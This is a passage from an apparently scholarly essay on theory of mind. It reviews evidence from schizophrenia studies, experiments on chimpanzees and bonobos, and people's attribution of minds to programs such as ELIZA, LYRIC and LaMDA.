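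The link between theory of mind and functioning varies with how researchers measure functioning. *The social cognitive and neural mechanisms that underlie social functioning*, a 2023 review, reports a correlation of 0.26 between theory of mind and social functioning, which researchers mostly assess with questionnaires. It reports a correlation of 0.50 with social skills, which they assess in structured settings such as role plays, but this figure rests on only three studies. *Functional Impairments and Theory of Mind Deficits in Schizophrenia* (Thibaudeau, Cellard and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that theory of mind was more closely linked to how patients perform on set tasks than to how they manage in daily life.

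The critics can use this to support their weak claim, that the tests don't measure what people rely on in everyday life. A role play in a clinic resembles a test, so people who do well on one would be expected to do well on the other. But a patient's daily life also depends on money, medication, housing and whether anyone will employ him, and these would weaken the link between test scores and daily life even if the tests measured the right ability. Thibaudeau and colleagues also found a relatively strong association with productive activities such as work and study, which take place outside the clinic.

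### Talking and being tested

Frith thought he could explain how patients might fail the tests and still understand their doctors. He argued that people mentalise automatically in conversation, whereas a test makes them reflect on what somebody thinks in a situation they are not part of. He compared this to a finding about Alzheimer's disease. Patients who couldn't say that "Susan went meetings" was ungrammatical still slowed down at the mistake when they read the sentence aloud, as healthy people do. He predicted that many patients with schizophrenia would fail the tests while mentalising normally in conversation.

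As further support, he cited an experiment by Wendy Clements and Josef Perner in which 90% of three-year-olds looked towards the door where Sally would appear if she acted on her false belief, though only 45% gave the right answer when asked. He expected the same pattern in patients. This evidence looks weaker now because other experiments on where toddlers look have often failed to replicate.

The evidence on patients is mixed. Csulak, Hajnal and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Mentalizing in Patients With Schizophrenia*, pooled five studies of 123 patients that measured mentalising without asking for a verbal answer. Patients did worse by 0.40 standard deviations, less than half the gap on ordinary tests. The studies also used different kinds of task. In two of them, participants had to choose the right ending for a wordless story, which is close to the comic-strip tests that Tsui and colleagues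 counted as ordinary.

*Spontaneous mentalizing in patients with schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Hajnal, Csulak and colleagues, 2025) mostly covers studies in which people describe moving triangles, like those in Heider and Simmel's film, without being told to talk about minds. When the triangles were meant to be coaxing or mocking each other, patients' descriptions fitted the intended story less well than healthy people's, by 0.97 standard deviations. So the deficit remains when nobody asks about beliefs, although people still have to put what they see into words. When the triangles moved at random, patients attributed no more intention to them than healthy people did. Frith had written that the purest evidence of too much mentalising would be paranoid patients who saw intentions in random movement. These results don't provide that evidence, but they come from patients in general, not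 specifically from paranoid patients like Daniel.

The critics would instead distinguish taking part in an interaction from watching one. Someone describing triangles is watching, whether or not anyone has mentioned minds, so patients could do much worse than healthy people on that task and still understand others well in conversation. The evidence that is difficult for the critics comes from an experiment by Champagne-Lavau and colleagues, who tested 31 outpatients and 29 healthy people of similar age and education on a comic-strip task and then on something closer to a conversation.

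The participant and the experimenter sat on either side of a screen, each with the same five abstract figures. The participant described the figures in order so that the experimenter could lay out a matching row. They did this four times, with a new order each time. People usually begin with a description such as "it looks like an angel" and soon only need to say "the angel", because they know the listener will remember which figure they mean.

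The patients' descriptions also became shorter. With the simpler figures, they used an average of 147 words in the first round and 44 in the fourth, compared with 164 and 35 for the healthy group. But the patients kept saying "an angel" when the healthy participants had moved on to "the angel", even though they remembered and reused their earlier descriptions. In the first round, the experimenter had to ask the patients for clarification 82 times and the healthy participants 39 times. By the third round, the experimenter asked the patients 15 times and the healthy participants not at all. Patients who did worse on the comic strips also did worse at describing the simpler figures, though not the harder ones.

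Champagne-Lavau and colleagues concluded that patients have difficulty keeping track of shared knowledge even in natural conversation. Their result counts against both Frith's prediction and the critics, since these patients were taking part in the conversation. But a speaker can say "it's an angel" for the fourth time and still be understood, so the choice of article is weak evidence about what he thinks the listener knows. The experimenter had also been told not to say "the angel" until the participant did. An ordinary partner might have said "Oh, the angel again", and the patient could have started using the phrase too. By the fourth round, the experimenter needed only five clarifications about the simpler figures across all 31 patients, and the patients answered every time.

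General difficulties with memory, attention or schooling may account for part of the gap on tests, but probably not all of it. Graham Pickup and Frith found that patients who failed questions about false beliefs could still answer similar questions about inaccurate maps.

The most plausible explanation of both results is that patients are less reliable than other people at working out what someone has in mind, and that conversation makes up for much of this. McCabe's recordings show what patients can do with a clinician who asks questions, notices confusion and states her own view. The tests show how they do on average without that help. The critics are right that we can learn little from the tests about how patients manage in conversation. But 80 hours of successful talk don't show that patients have no difficulty, because the clinician was helping them.

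In 2004 Frith asked for a study that measured the same patients' conversation and their test scores. Champagne-Lavau and colleagues did nearly this, but used a puzzle instead of free conversation. A better study would record patients and healthy people talking to a doctor, a relative and a stranger. Someone who didn't know their diagnoses or test scores would then count the misunderstandings and note how the speakers corrected them. If Frith was right about conversation, patients with low scores should have no more misunderstandings than patients with high scores. If conversation compensates for a real difficulty, the low scorers should have more, especially with the stranger.

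## Chimpanzees and bonobos

Unlike a patient with schizophrenia, an ape can't tell anyone what it thinks others believe, so psychologists have to infer this from its behaviour. Premack and Woodruff, who began this research, let a chimpanzee answer by choosing photographs.

### Sarah's choices

Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, had come to a laboratory from Africa before she was a year old, learned a simple visual language, and taken tests five days a week for ten years. Premack and Woodruff showed her four short videos of a man in a cage like hers, trying to get some bananas. The bananas hung overhead or lay outside the bars. In one video a box was in the way, and in another a box was weighed down by cement blocks. Her trainer paused each video near the end, gave her two photographs and left the room so that he couldn't give her hints. One photograph showed a solution, such as the man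 stepping onto a box. Sarah put her choice beside the television and rang a bell to call the trainer back.

She chose the solution 21 times out of 24. All three mistakes came on the problem with the cement blocks, perhaps because a chimpanzee is strong enough to move the box without unloading it. Premack and Woodruff then gave her problems she had only seen people deal with, such as a man shivering beside a heater that had gone out. She had to pick a burning roll of paper, which her trainers used to light the heater, over an unlit one and a burnt-out one. On this and similar problems she made one mistake in twelve choices.

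Next, Premack and Woodruff made videos of her favourite trainer, Keith, and of a man she disliked, whom they called Bill. She could choose between a photograph of the man succeeding and one of him failing, usually in an accident such as falling over the box. She chose success for Keith eight times out of eight and for Bill only twice out of eight. So she wasn't just choosing what she would do in the actor's place. But as Premack and Woodruff recognised, she may have been choosing what she would like to see happen to each man. In that case, her choices show how she felt about Bill but little about what she thought he wanted or knew.

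Premack and Woodruff also filmed a four-year-old girl and a woman doing the same six tasks, to see whether Sarah would expect more of the adult. Sarah chose the correct solution five times out of six for each of them. The researchers then remembered that children of four and a half can do all six tasks.

Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, objected that we can't interpret Sarah's choices of photographs without knowing what she thinks her task is. Psychologists have the same difficulty with a three-year-old who may hear "Where will Maxi look?" as "Where should he look?" Bennett suggested replacing the photographs with a situation where the sensible thing for an ape to do depends on what her partner is about to do. Experimenters would vary what the partner had seen, and how the ape went after her own food would show what she expected him to do.

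According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024), Bennett, Daniel Dennett and Gilbert Harman all recommended testing whether apes understand false beliefs. In Dennett's version, a chimpanzee watches a man put the key to a locker full of bananas in one box, then sees "Sneaky Pete" move it to another. If she understands beliefs, she should expect the man to look in the first box. Wimmer and Perner used a similar idea in Maxi's story. Children can point to a cupboard when asked, but for decades nobody found a good way for apes to show what they expected.

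### What a rival can see

Many researchers turned to the easier question of whether apes know what others can see. In 1996 Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy let chimpanzees beg for food from one of two people, only one of whom could see them. The chimpanzees avoided a person whose back was turned but would beg from a person with a bucket over her head. Children aged two to five did well on the same tests. Povinelli and Eddy concluded that there was little evidence that young chimpanzees understand seeing as a mental state.

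But chimpanzees seldom have to choose which of two people to beg from, and those tested on this had needed hundreds of training trials to learn it. Chimpanzees are also more used to competing for food than to being given it. In 2000 Brian Hare, Josep Call, Bryan Agnetta and Michael Tomasello designed an experiment around competition. A low-ranking chimpanzee and a high-ranking one, who would take any food they both wanted, waited on opposite sides of an enclosure. One piece of food lay in the open, and another lay behind a barrier where only the low-ranking chimpanzee could see it. The experimenters opened the doors and gave the low-ranking chimpanzee a short head start. Low-ranking chimpanzees reliably went for the food that their rival couldn't see.

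Later experiments varied whether the rival had seen the food before, and whether an ape could reach it through a transparent or an opaque tunnel. Call and Tomasello (2008) thought there was solid evidence that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but none that they understand false beliefs.

### The logical problem

Lulu may have realised that Rex couldn't see the food behind the barrier and so wouldn't go for it. Or she may simply have learned that rivals go for food when nothing stands between it and their eyes. Povinelli had begun as an enthusiast for theory of mind in chimpanzees, but he came to think that experiments like this could never decide between the two explanations. He developed the argument with Derek Penn and Jennifer Vonk. If Lulu is mindreading, she connects three things:

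- where the food is and which way Rex is facing,
- what Rex sees, and
- what Rex will do.

An ape who can work out from observable cues what a rival sees, and from that what he will do, could also predict his behaviour directly from the cues, and that prediction is all she needs to win the food. Whatever apes do, a sceptic can therefore say that they are only reading behaviour. Penn and Povinelli have never disputed that chimpanzees act as if they understood that others see things. In *Chimpanzee minds* (2003), Povinelli and Vonk suggested that humans and chimpanzees share an old ability to classify behaviour, and that humans later evolved a further system that reinterprets the same behaviour in mental terms.

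The argument proves too much, because it would also count against mindreading in people. Ben could have got by with the rule that people who find a hook empty and pat their pockets will go on searching until someone tells them where the keys are. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, compares the logical problem to one the philosopher Carl Hempel described in 1958. If a theory uses something unobservable to connect two observations, we can always leave it out and connect the observations directly. Physicists could do without electrons in this way, but that doesn't mean they should. Mindreaders always rely on some observable cue, so a sceptic can always credit them with knowing only the cue.

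Halina concludes that no single experiment could solve the problem, but that many experiments together can provide good evidence. A rival may fail to see food because he has turned away, his eyes are closed or a barrier is in the way. These situations look quite different, so if apes treat them all alike, the best explanation is that they are responding to whether he can see. Sceptics can add another behavioural rule to explain each new result, but only after the result is known. Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers counted at least nine rules that Penn and Povinelli needed to explain the experiments done by 2007. Bennett suggested in 1978 that crediting an ape with beliefs about beliefs is justified when the purely behavioural account of her reasoning becomes dauntingly complicated.

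The philosopher Robert Lurz thinks the situations do have something observable in common, namely whether there is a clear line from the rival's eyes to the food. Cameron Buckner answers that working this out in every case would be as demanding as mindreading. Butterfill raises a harder objection for Halina, that an animal might keep track of what others see in many different circumstances without representing them as seeing. But using cues doesn't show that an animal represents only the cues. In The Brains Blog's *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly* (2013), Tadeusz Zawidzki notes that we detect poison through its effects on our senses and still represent it as poison.

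The philosopher Kristin Andrews objects to the standard of proof applied to animals. In *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2011), she observes that psychologists readily credit one-year-olds with beliefs and desires although one-year-olds can't describe them. In her view, we should credit an animal with a mental state on the same degree of evidence. The attribution should also help us predict what the animal does and take account of what is normal for its species. Researchers usually start by assuming that apes lack an ability and look for evidence that they have it, but if researchers find none, they should conclude that they don't know whether apes have the ability.

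Andrews also thinks that predictions are poor evidence of mindreading, because apes can often predict each other from habit. In *Explaining without language*, on The Brains Blog, she proposes looking instead for animals that try to explain behaviour. She imagines a scout who has led his party to the wrong place, takes them back to the landmark where he went wrong, and gestures that they need to go another way. She hasn't seen animals do this. Even if they did, a sceptic could still say that the scout was only correcting the route, not explaining anything. Andrews also comes close to the critics of theory of mind when she argues that mindreading isn't needed for teaching or agency, and that the core of agency is already present in chimpanzee communities.

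### A man with a stick

In 1998 Heyes, who is sceptical about mindreading in apes, proposed an experiment to get round the logical problem. An ape would try on two pairs of goggles that looked alike except for the colour of their frames. She could see through one pair but not the other. Later she would meet someone wearing one of the pairs. Nothing in that person's face or posture would show whether he could see, so the ape would have to rely on her own experience of the goggles.

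Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and their colleagues found a way to test apes on false beliefs. They adapted films that psychologists had used with toddlers and recorded where the apes looked. In one film, a person in a gorilla suit, called King Kong, hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks. The man goes to get a long stick. While he is away, King Kong leaves the scene, and the man returns to beat a haystack. In another film, a stone is hidden in one of two boxes.

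The team showed the films to 40 great apes, including chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Duke Today (2016) reports that the apes looked first and longest at the place where the man had last seen what he was looking for. In one experiment, 17 of the 22 apes who clearly looked at either hiding place looked first at the one where the man should have expected to find it. In the other, 20 of 30 did. Chance could easily explain the second result alone, but is unlikely to explain both together.

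Other laboratories could not repeat the toddler results on which the researchers modelled their films, so we should be cautious about the ape result too. Heyes suggested that simple processes of attention and memory might have directed the apes' eyes. Krupenye's team tested this in 2017 by replacing the people with moving shapes, and found no significant tendency to look at the correct place. But the apes looked ahead much less often in this version, which weakens the comparison.

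In 2019 Kano, Krupenye and their colleagues combined the film with Heyes's idea, using a barrier in place of goggles. The barrier always looked opaque from a distance, but some apes learned close up that they could see through it, while others learned that they couldn't. Then they all watched a film in which somebody moved an object while a man was behind such a barrier. The apes who had found the barrier opaque tended to expect him to search in the old place, while those who had found it transparent did not. Discover Wildlife quotes Kano's conclusion that humans are not the only animals who can see "mind" in another.

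This is probably the best experimental evidence that apes do more than behaviour-reading. Both groups saw the man do the same things, so a rule about his movements can't explain why they expected different things of him. A sceptic could still adapt Andrews's 2005 objection to the goggles design and say that the apes had learned what one can't do behind the barrier, such as follow a moving object. But the apes would also have to learn that rule from their own experience and apply it to somebody else.

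The result is also awkward for the critics of theory of mind, because nothing in the man's conduct showed that he couldn't see. They can reply that public conduct includes its circumstances, and that an ape who knows the barrier is opaque sees a man with a screen in front of his face. That is fair, but the ape learned about the screen by looking at it herself, which fits the simulation theorists' view that we understand others by drawing on our own case.

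### Pointing out a grape

Bennett had wanted a situation where an ape needs a partner whose knowledge varies. *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) came close to this. A bonobo watched someone hide a treat, such as a grape, under one of several cups. Luke Townrow, who sat opposite, either saw where it went or had his view blocked. He then asked where the treat was and, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Bonobos Know What You Don’t, They’ll Tell You*, waited ten seconds. If he found the treat, the bonobo got it.

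Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind. According to Slashdot's *Bonobos Can Tell When They Know Something You Don't*, the bonobos pointed in about 20 per cent more trials when Townrow hadn't seen the grape, and about 1.5 seconds sooner. One bonobo, Kanzi, sometimes tapped several times to get Townrow's attention.

This experiment should suit the critics because the bonobos dealt with a partner rather than watching a film about strangers. The partner needed to know something, and the bonobos told him, as two-year-olds did in O'Neill's experiment with the toy on the high shelf.

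There were only three bonobos, however, and Catherine Crockford, who studies wild chimpanzees, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of them showed the effect. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, points out that the bonobos had practice trials before and during the tests in which Townrow saw the grape being hidden and gave it to them whether or not they pointed. They could have learned from these trials that they didn't need to point when he had watched. Tauzin cites other experiments, with larger samples and no such training, and suggests that spontaneously adjusting communication to a partner's knowledge in new situations may be specific to humans.

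Tauzin's explanation accounts for why the bonobos pointed less when Townrow had seen the grape. Under this explanation, they still noticed whether he had been watching and treated it as relevant to getting the grape. The critics would add that people also learn a great deal about each other by finding out when they need to speak.

### The choice that Bavidge and Ground reject

Povinelli and his opponents agree that Lulu can observe only a head, a pair of eyes and a line from the eyes to a banana. They disagree about whether she also attributes an invisible mental state. In "Do Animals Need a 'Theory of Mind'?", a chapter in Leudar and Costall's book, Bavidge and Ground reject this shared starting point.

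*Do animals need a ‘theory of mind’?* (2008), a post on the philosopher's blog In the Space of Reasons, describes how Ground presented the argument to a seminar that year. He quoted the psychologist Julian Jaynes on an experiment by Gordon Gallup, in which chimpanzees used to mirrors rubbed off a spot they saw on their foreheads. Jaynes denied that this was clear evidence of self-awareness, because "we do not see our conscious selves in mirrors". He thought the chimpanzee had only learned how points in the mirror correspond to points on his body. Ground thought that this took for granted Descartes's division between an observable body and a hidden mind, and that behaviourists keep the same division when they describe behaviour as what is left once the mind has been removed. If we give up the division, we can say that animals express their minds in what they do. Then we don't need a theory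 to see that a cat has a mind, and animals don't need one to recognise minds in each other.

On this view, Lulu is dealing with a rival, Rex, who has spotted the banana and means to have it. Saying that he is looking at it already says something about his point of view, and Lulu can see this as plainly as his size. She neither reads bare movements nor infers something behind them. Describing his behaviour as a line from his eyes to the banana leaves out the looking.

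Ground (2013), in *Listen to the Lion*, defends what he calls a principle of parity, which holds that philosophical arguments about mind that convince us in the human case should also convince us in the animal case unless somebody gives a further reason why not. If a man were watching a rabbit, we would say that he was thinking about it. Ground thinks we should say the same of a dog, though he allows that it doesn't think in the way some philosophers mean.

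At the seminar, Ground also argued against a view he attributed to McDowell, that a creature can express only what it can think, that thinking requires concepts, and that concepts require language. He said that animals deal with their surroundings in a structured enough way to experience a world. The blogger doubted that this was enough, because a dog that reliably distinguishes rabbits from cats still can't conclude that what it is chasing is a mammal, as someone with the concept of a rabbit can. On the blogger's view, we would therefore have to translate whatever the dog has in mind into our own concepts before we could say what it was thinking. Ground admitted that his view had problems, but he thought it better than denying that animals have minds, or taking the human mind as the model and subtracting language.

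The argument is more convincing about whether apes have minds than about whether they understand minds. Premack and Woodruff describe a trainer who kept the food for himself whenever he found it and always directed Sarah to the empty container. After two or three sessions, she threw so many hard, sharp objects at him that they stopped the experiment for safety. Anyone there could see, without applying a theory, that she was furious, but not whether she was angry with him for lying or just for sending her to the wrong place. Premack and Woodruff began another experiment to find out.

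The same is true of Lulu. If she sees that Rex is looking at the banana, and isn't just reacting to which way his head points, she should also take account of whether his eyes are closed or a barrier blocks his view, and remember later that he has seen it. Halina would ask for the same evidence. Bavidge and Ground are right that an ape could respond to something other than "mere behaviour" or "a hidden mind", but we still have to find out how much an ape understands about looking. The sceptics can accept some of this. In 2012 Povinelli wrote a paper with Gallagher, who defends direct perception, comparing their accounts of how chimpanzees, infants and adults understand each other.

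### Grins, buckets and what could count against the view

Ground wants us to start from our ordinary dealings with animals, but these are often misleading. When a chimpanzee in an advertisement bares its teeth, most people see a happy ape, but chimpanzees often make this face when they are frightened or submitting to another. Anyone who thinks we simply see animals' minds in their behaviour has to explain how so many people can see the wrong thing.

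The critics can answer that a criterion belongs to a way of life. People who have lived among chimpanzees see fear in the grin, just as people who know the street may not be fooled by the burglar on the steps. This is plausible, but primatologists also learned what the grin means by recording when chimpanzees make it and what happens next. They were collecting evidence, much as Maya would if she worked out what a long light on the porch means. The principle of parity needs Andrews's conditions, which require an attribution to fit the species and to predict something. With them, the critics' position doesn't license anthropomorphism, and it guards against the opposite mistake, which the primatologist Frans de Waal calls "anthropodenial".

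It is less clear that any experiment could contradict Bavidge and Ground. They can say that the situation is bizarre for a chimpanzee if chimpanzees beg from a person with a bucket on her head, and that animals see each other's minds if chimpanzees succeed with a rival. Reddy and Morris complained that no behaviour of babies could count against theory of mind, and the same complaint applies to Bavidge and Ground.

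Some of the critics' claims can be tested. If understanding others depends on taking part, apes should do much worse as spectators. The haystack and barrier experiments count against this, since those apes did well while watching a film of people who couldn't respond to them. So do the begging experiments, in which apes took part but still begged from people with buckets on their heads. The critics would do better to say that apes' performance depends on whether they are used to the kind of interaction the experiment involves. Chimpanzees spend their lives competing with higher-ranking animals and seldom have to choose between two people holding food.

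### How the apes grew up

If apes learn to understand others by dealing with them, their upbringing should matter a great deal. In 2010 David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins called the chimpanzees in most experiments BIZARRE, for "barren, institutional, zoo, and other rare rearing environments". They were alluding to the complaint that psychologists rely too much on students from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. In 2019 they argued that claims of human superiority in social intelligence usually rest on comparing Western children with captive apes with little experience of how Westerners interact. Experimenters also test the two groups differently.

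In a study that compares two-year-olds with chimpanzees, the child has lived with a family that talks to her, points things out and plays with her all day, and the person testing her is a member of her own species. The chimpanzee may have grown up in a nursery or an enclosure, and the person testing it is a member of another species. If the child does better, the experiment can't show whether this is because she is human or because of how she has lived. Upbringing clearly matters in humans, since deaf children whose parents don't sign pass the false-belief test late.

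In 2009 Marinus van IJzendoorn, Bard and their colleagues reported that nursery chimpanzees given extra, responsive care were less easily distressed than those given standard care, and did better on a test of mental development at nine months. The test measured general development, so the result doesn't show that they understood others better.

Kanzi, the most striking example of an unusual upbringing, spent his life in research centres among people and learned to communicate with them by pointing to symbols. In a 2026 study by Amalia Bastos and Krupenye, an experimenter pretended to pour juice into cups and then to empty one of them. Scientific American reports that Kanzi pointed to the cup that still held pretend juice more often than chance. He did the same with pretend grapes, and he usually chose real juice over pretend juice.

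Leslie thought that pretending and understanding belief depend on the same mechanism, so a theory-theorist might be encouraged. But Kanzi only had to keep track of the game, not consider what the experimenter believed. Natalie Awad Schwob, who once worked with him, told National Geographic's *Can bonobos use their imagination?* that she would like to see the experiment done with apes who had a more typical upbringing. Kanzi died in 2025, and it may be hard to find another ape who can do what he did. *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents* tested whether he could keep track of where particular people were hiding. The researchers also began training four of his companions for the study, but they had little time and gave up on all four, because two never began pointing at people and the other two made little progress.

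Kanzi's abilities fit the critics' view that understanding comes from a history of dealing with others. They also fit theory-theory, since an ape who spends more time with people has more evidence about how people behave. Studies of apes like Kanzi can't show what bonobos normally understand about each other.

Wild chimpanzees provide better evidence of that. In 2012 Crockford and her colleagues reported an experiment in Uganda in which they put a model snake on a path that chimpanzees used. Those that found it were more likely to give an alarm call when others in the group hadn't yet seen the snake or heard a warning. These chimpanzees had grown up among their own kind, and nobody had trained them or rewarded them with food. A sceptic can still say that the chimpanzees were responding to where the others had been and what the others had heard, but people usually know who needs warning in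 the same way.

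## ELIZA and the minds people find in machines

Ground thinks anyone can see that a cat has a mind from what it does. In the 1960s, some people thought ELIZA, a computer program that could only type, had a mind. This is awkward for the critics of theory of mind. If others can see people's minds in what they say and do, a program that says the right things seems to qualify as having a mind too.

### How ELIZA chose its replies

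Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. The user typed a sentence at a terminal and the program typed one back. It followed a script that ranked keywords by importance and gave rules for turning a sentence containing a keyword into a reply. The most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk by reflecting back what they said.

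In the conversation that Weizenbaum published in 1966, a woman types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." ELIZA finds no keyword before the comma, so it drops "Well". It then finds the keyword "my" and changes "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", which gives "your boyfriend made you come here". The first rule for this keyword applies to words like "mother" and "father", and would have produced a question about her family. "Boyfriend" isn't one of those words, so ELIZA uses the second rule, which splits the sentence into the part before "your", the word "your" and the part after it. The first reply listed under this rule is "your" followed by the last part, so ELIZA types "Your boyfriend made you come here."

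ELIZA also stores a sentence built from the woman's remark about her boyfriend. Later it asks what else comes to mind when she thinks of her father, and she types "Bullies." ELIZA replies with the stored sentence, asking whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come to the session. From a therapist, this would be a shrewd hint that the boyfriend is a bully too, but ELIZA uses the sentence only because its script has no rule for the word "bullies".

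When ELIZA has nothing stored, it types something like "Please go on." Weizenbaum made the program imitate a therapist because patients expect therapists to evade questions and seem ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

According to Shrager's *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as a tool for studying how people and machines interpret and misinterpret each other, not as a chatbot. He had long been interested in how little it takes to impress people, and in 1962 he published a short article about a program for the board game gomoku under the title "How to make a computer appear intelligent". Even so, the reaction to ELIZA surprised him. Some of his office staff wanted to be alone with it, though they knew it was a program. He wrote in 1976 that very brief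 contact with such a program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". In the 1990s the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named the tendency to credit programs with far more understanding than they have the "ELIZA effect", and compared it to a virus that keeps mutating.

"Delusion" is an odd word for the office staff, though, because a deluded person believes something false, and the staff knew they were typing to a program.

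### Random advice

Harold Garfinkel, the founder of ethnomethodology, worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968 and explained its success differently. He never published this work, but Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023) reconstructed it in *Machine Down* from the printouts, notes and tape recordings he left behind.

Garfinkel had been running experiments with random answers since 1946. In a version from the late 1950s, he told volunteers that they were trying out a new kind of psychotherapy. They used a microphone to ask a "counsellor" questions about a serious personal problem, and the counsellor could answer only yes or no. After each answer, they switched off the microphone and commented on what they had heard. The answers were random, but the volunteers took them as advice. They often said they could see at a glance what the counsellor had in mind. If an answer puzzled them,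 they asked another question to find out what he meant, or waited for a later answer to make sense of it.

Garfinkel explained this by what he called trust conditions. People who talk to each other assume that they are all following the same rules, and that the others assume this too. Trust in this sense has little to do with liking or relying on someone. People treat one another as competent until someone shows otherwise. They can change the rules if everyone accepts the change, and they let small oddities pass in the hope that these will soon make sense. Under these conditions, someone who gets a strange answer tries to make sense of it. If Annie had asked Zebrach about roads, for example, he might have thought she meant shelters for drivers.

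ELIZA does little of its part in this arrangement, so the user has to do more. When it asks the woman whether "Bullies" has to do with her boyfriend, she has to find the connection. Garfinkel told Weizenbaum's colleagues that ELIZA supplies only half of each exchange, and nobody can understand what it is doing without "the other violinist", meaning the user. Eisenmann and colleagues add that the extra work made users feel more involved and more satisfied, just as the volunteers had often been more satisfied with random answers.

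This explains the office staff's behaviour better than delusion does, since a person can look for sense in a reply while knowing that a program produced it. The claim about satisfaction is weaker, because it rests mainly on the earlier experiments. Eisenmann and colleagues mention that the staff may also have liked ELIZA because they could tell it things in private. Or they may just have been having fun.

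Weizenbaum was closer to Garfinkel than the word "delusion" suggests. In an interview that Shrager quotes, he told the writer Pamela McCorduck that people at cocktail parties often keep a conversation going without fully understanding each other. He thought people needed this "illusion of mutual understanding" even in serious discussion, and said, "It's not cheating." He and Garfinkel agreed that people are generous listeners but disagreed about whether it is a mistake to be generous to a machine.

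### Why Garfinkel wanted the machine to break down

In 1969 Garfinkel moved on to LYRIC, a program for teaching physics and mathematics at the University of California, Los Angeles. He and his student William Korn wrote conversational scripts for it. One replied "Your what?" whenever the user typed "my", and two others shuffled the replies at random.

In one run, Garfinkel answered the program's questions with "Uh", "Well" and long rows of dots. The program replied that it understood perfectly and prompted him for more. When he typed that he was still trying to think, it twice returned a question about what he thought about it. Finally it printed that its opinion wasn't important, followed by "MACHINE DOWN". Korn typed in the words of a Beatles song until the program printed an excuse that it had to return control to its supervisor.

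Eisenmann and colleagues think that Garfinkel wanted the machine to break down. People rarely notice the expectations they bring to a conversation until somebody violates them, so he caused trouble on purpose, as he had in other experiments. LYRIC treated each hesitation, such as "Uh...", as a finished remark and answered it, where a person would probably have waited. This makes it easier to notice how much listeners contribute to a conversation by staying silent.

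Garfinkel left little explanation of what he was doing, so we have to infer part of his purpose. The archive holds only fifteen LYRIC runs, which probably stopped because he didn't get the money to continue. He and Korn were also trying to cause trouble, so the runs show where the program failed but not how long an ordinary user would have kept making sense of it.

### Photocopiers, salesmen and kitchen speakers

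Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who knew Garfinkel's work, studied such users at Xerox's research centre in California. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she filmed pairs of people working out how to use a large photocopier with a help system that guessed what they were trying to do and displayed instructions. The machine could register only actions that changed its state, such as raising the cover or pressing a button, and not the users' talk or their puzzlement over the display.

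The users knew it was a machine, but they still interpreted it as they would a person. If nothing happened, they took the pause to mean they had done something wrong. If they made a mistake the machine couldn't detect, it displayed the next instruction, which they took as confirmation that all was well. The radio host and his caller misunderstood each other in the same way, but the caller could ring back, whereas the photocopier could not detect the misunderstanding.

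More recent studies give mixed evidence on whether people treat machines as conversational partners. Marc Relieu and colleagues studied Lenny, a set of recordings of a rambling old man that people play to unwanted telephone salesmen. The recordings play in a fixed order whatever the salesman says, so Lenny is simpler than ELIZA, yet salesmen keep talking to him because they take his vagueness for old age. In 2018 Martin Porcheron and colleagues described how households used a voice-operated speaker. Family members would discuss how to word a request, and they treated the replies as a device's output rather than as part of the conversation. In other settings, according to a 2023 study by Andrei Korbut, people do treat chatbots as conversational partners.

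Graham Button, Jeff Coulter, John Lee and Wes Sharrock took a harder line in *Computers, Minds and Conduct* (1995). They deny that computers think or converse, and regard this as a point about what those words mean, which better engineering could not change. Coulter's distinction between following a rule and merely fitting it applies to ELIZA, which executes rules for rearranging strings of letters. Its replies fit the conventions of conversation, but the program does not follow those conventions. The argument will convince only people who already accept this account of what "think" and "converse" mean.

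Garfinkel avoided the question of whether a machine really has a mind. At a meeting in 1964, the sociologist Erving Goffman said that witches are obviously not real and that sociologists should correct people who think they are. Garfinkel replied that a sociologist had "god damn better believe in witches", meaning that the job was to explain in detail how some communities come to treat witches as real. Eisenmann and colleagues take the same attitude to ELIZA's intelligence. They also write that people can't read the minds of others, "be they machines, people, or spirits". Leudar and Costall could not accept that without qualification, because if it means that minds are out of reach, it restores the gap between people and other minds that they want to abolish. And describing how people come to treat a machine as if it had a mind doesn't settle whether it has one.

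### LaMDA and the Munich study

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, and published an interview with it as evidence. Google fired him, and commentators attributed his belief to the ELIZA effect. When Lemoine asked about ELIZA in the interview, LaMDA replied that ELIZA was an impressive piece of programming but only a collection of keywords, whereas LaMDA used language "with understanding and intelligence".

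In a note on one of his LYRIC runs, Garfinkel distinguished a conversation as it happens from the "docile text" it leaves behind. Lemoine offered such a text as proof of a mind, while his critics thought it showed he was gullible. If what Garfinkel wrote about LYRIC also applies here, neither side could see in the text the work Lemoine had done to make sense of the replies as they came.

Garfinkel's explanation is hard to apply to LaMDA, however. He thought programs like ELIZA were useful for research because the researcher knows the machine's rules and the user doesn't, so anything the rules can't account for must come from the user. LaMDA was a language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, and nobody can list its rules as Weizenbaum listed ELIZA's. De Santis and Rizzi (2025) suggest in *Noosemia* that this opacity, together with fluent language,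 now leads people to find minds in machines. They base the idea partly on their own first encounters with chatbots and do not test it. Still, they are right that something has changed. We know that ELIZA's users supplied nearly all the meaning because we can read its script, but we can only guess whether LaMDA's users did the same.

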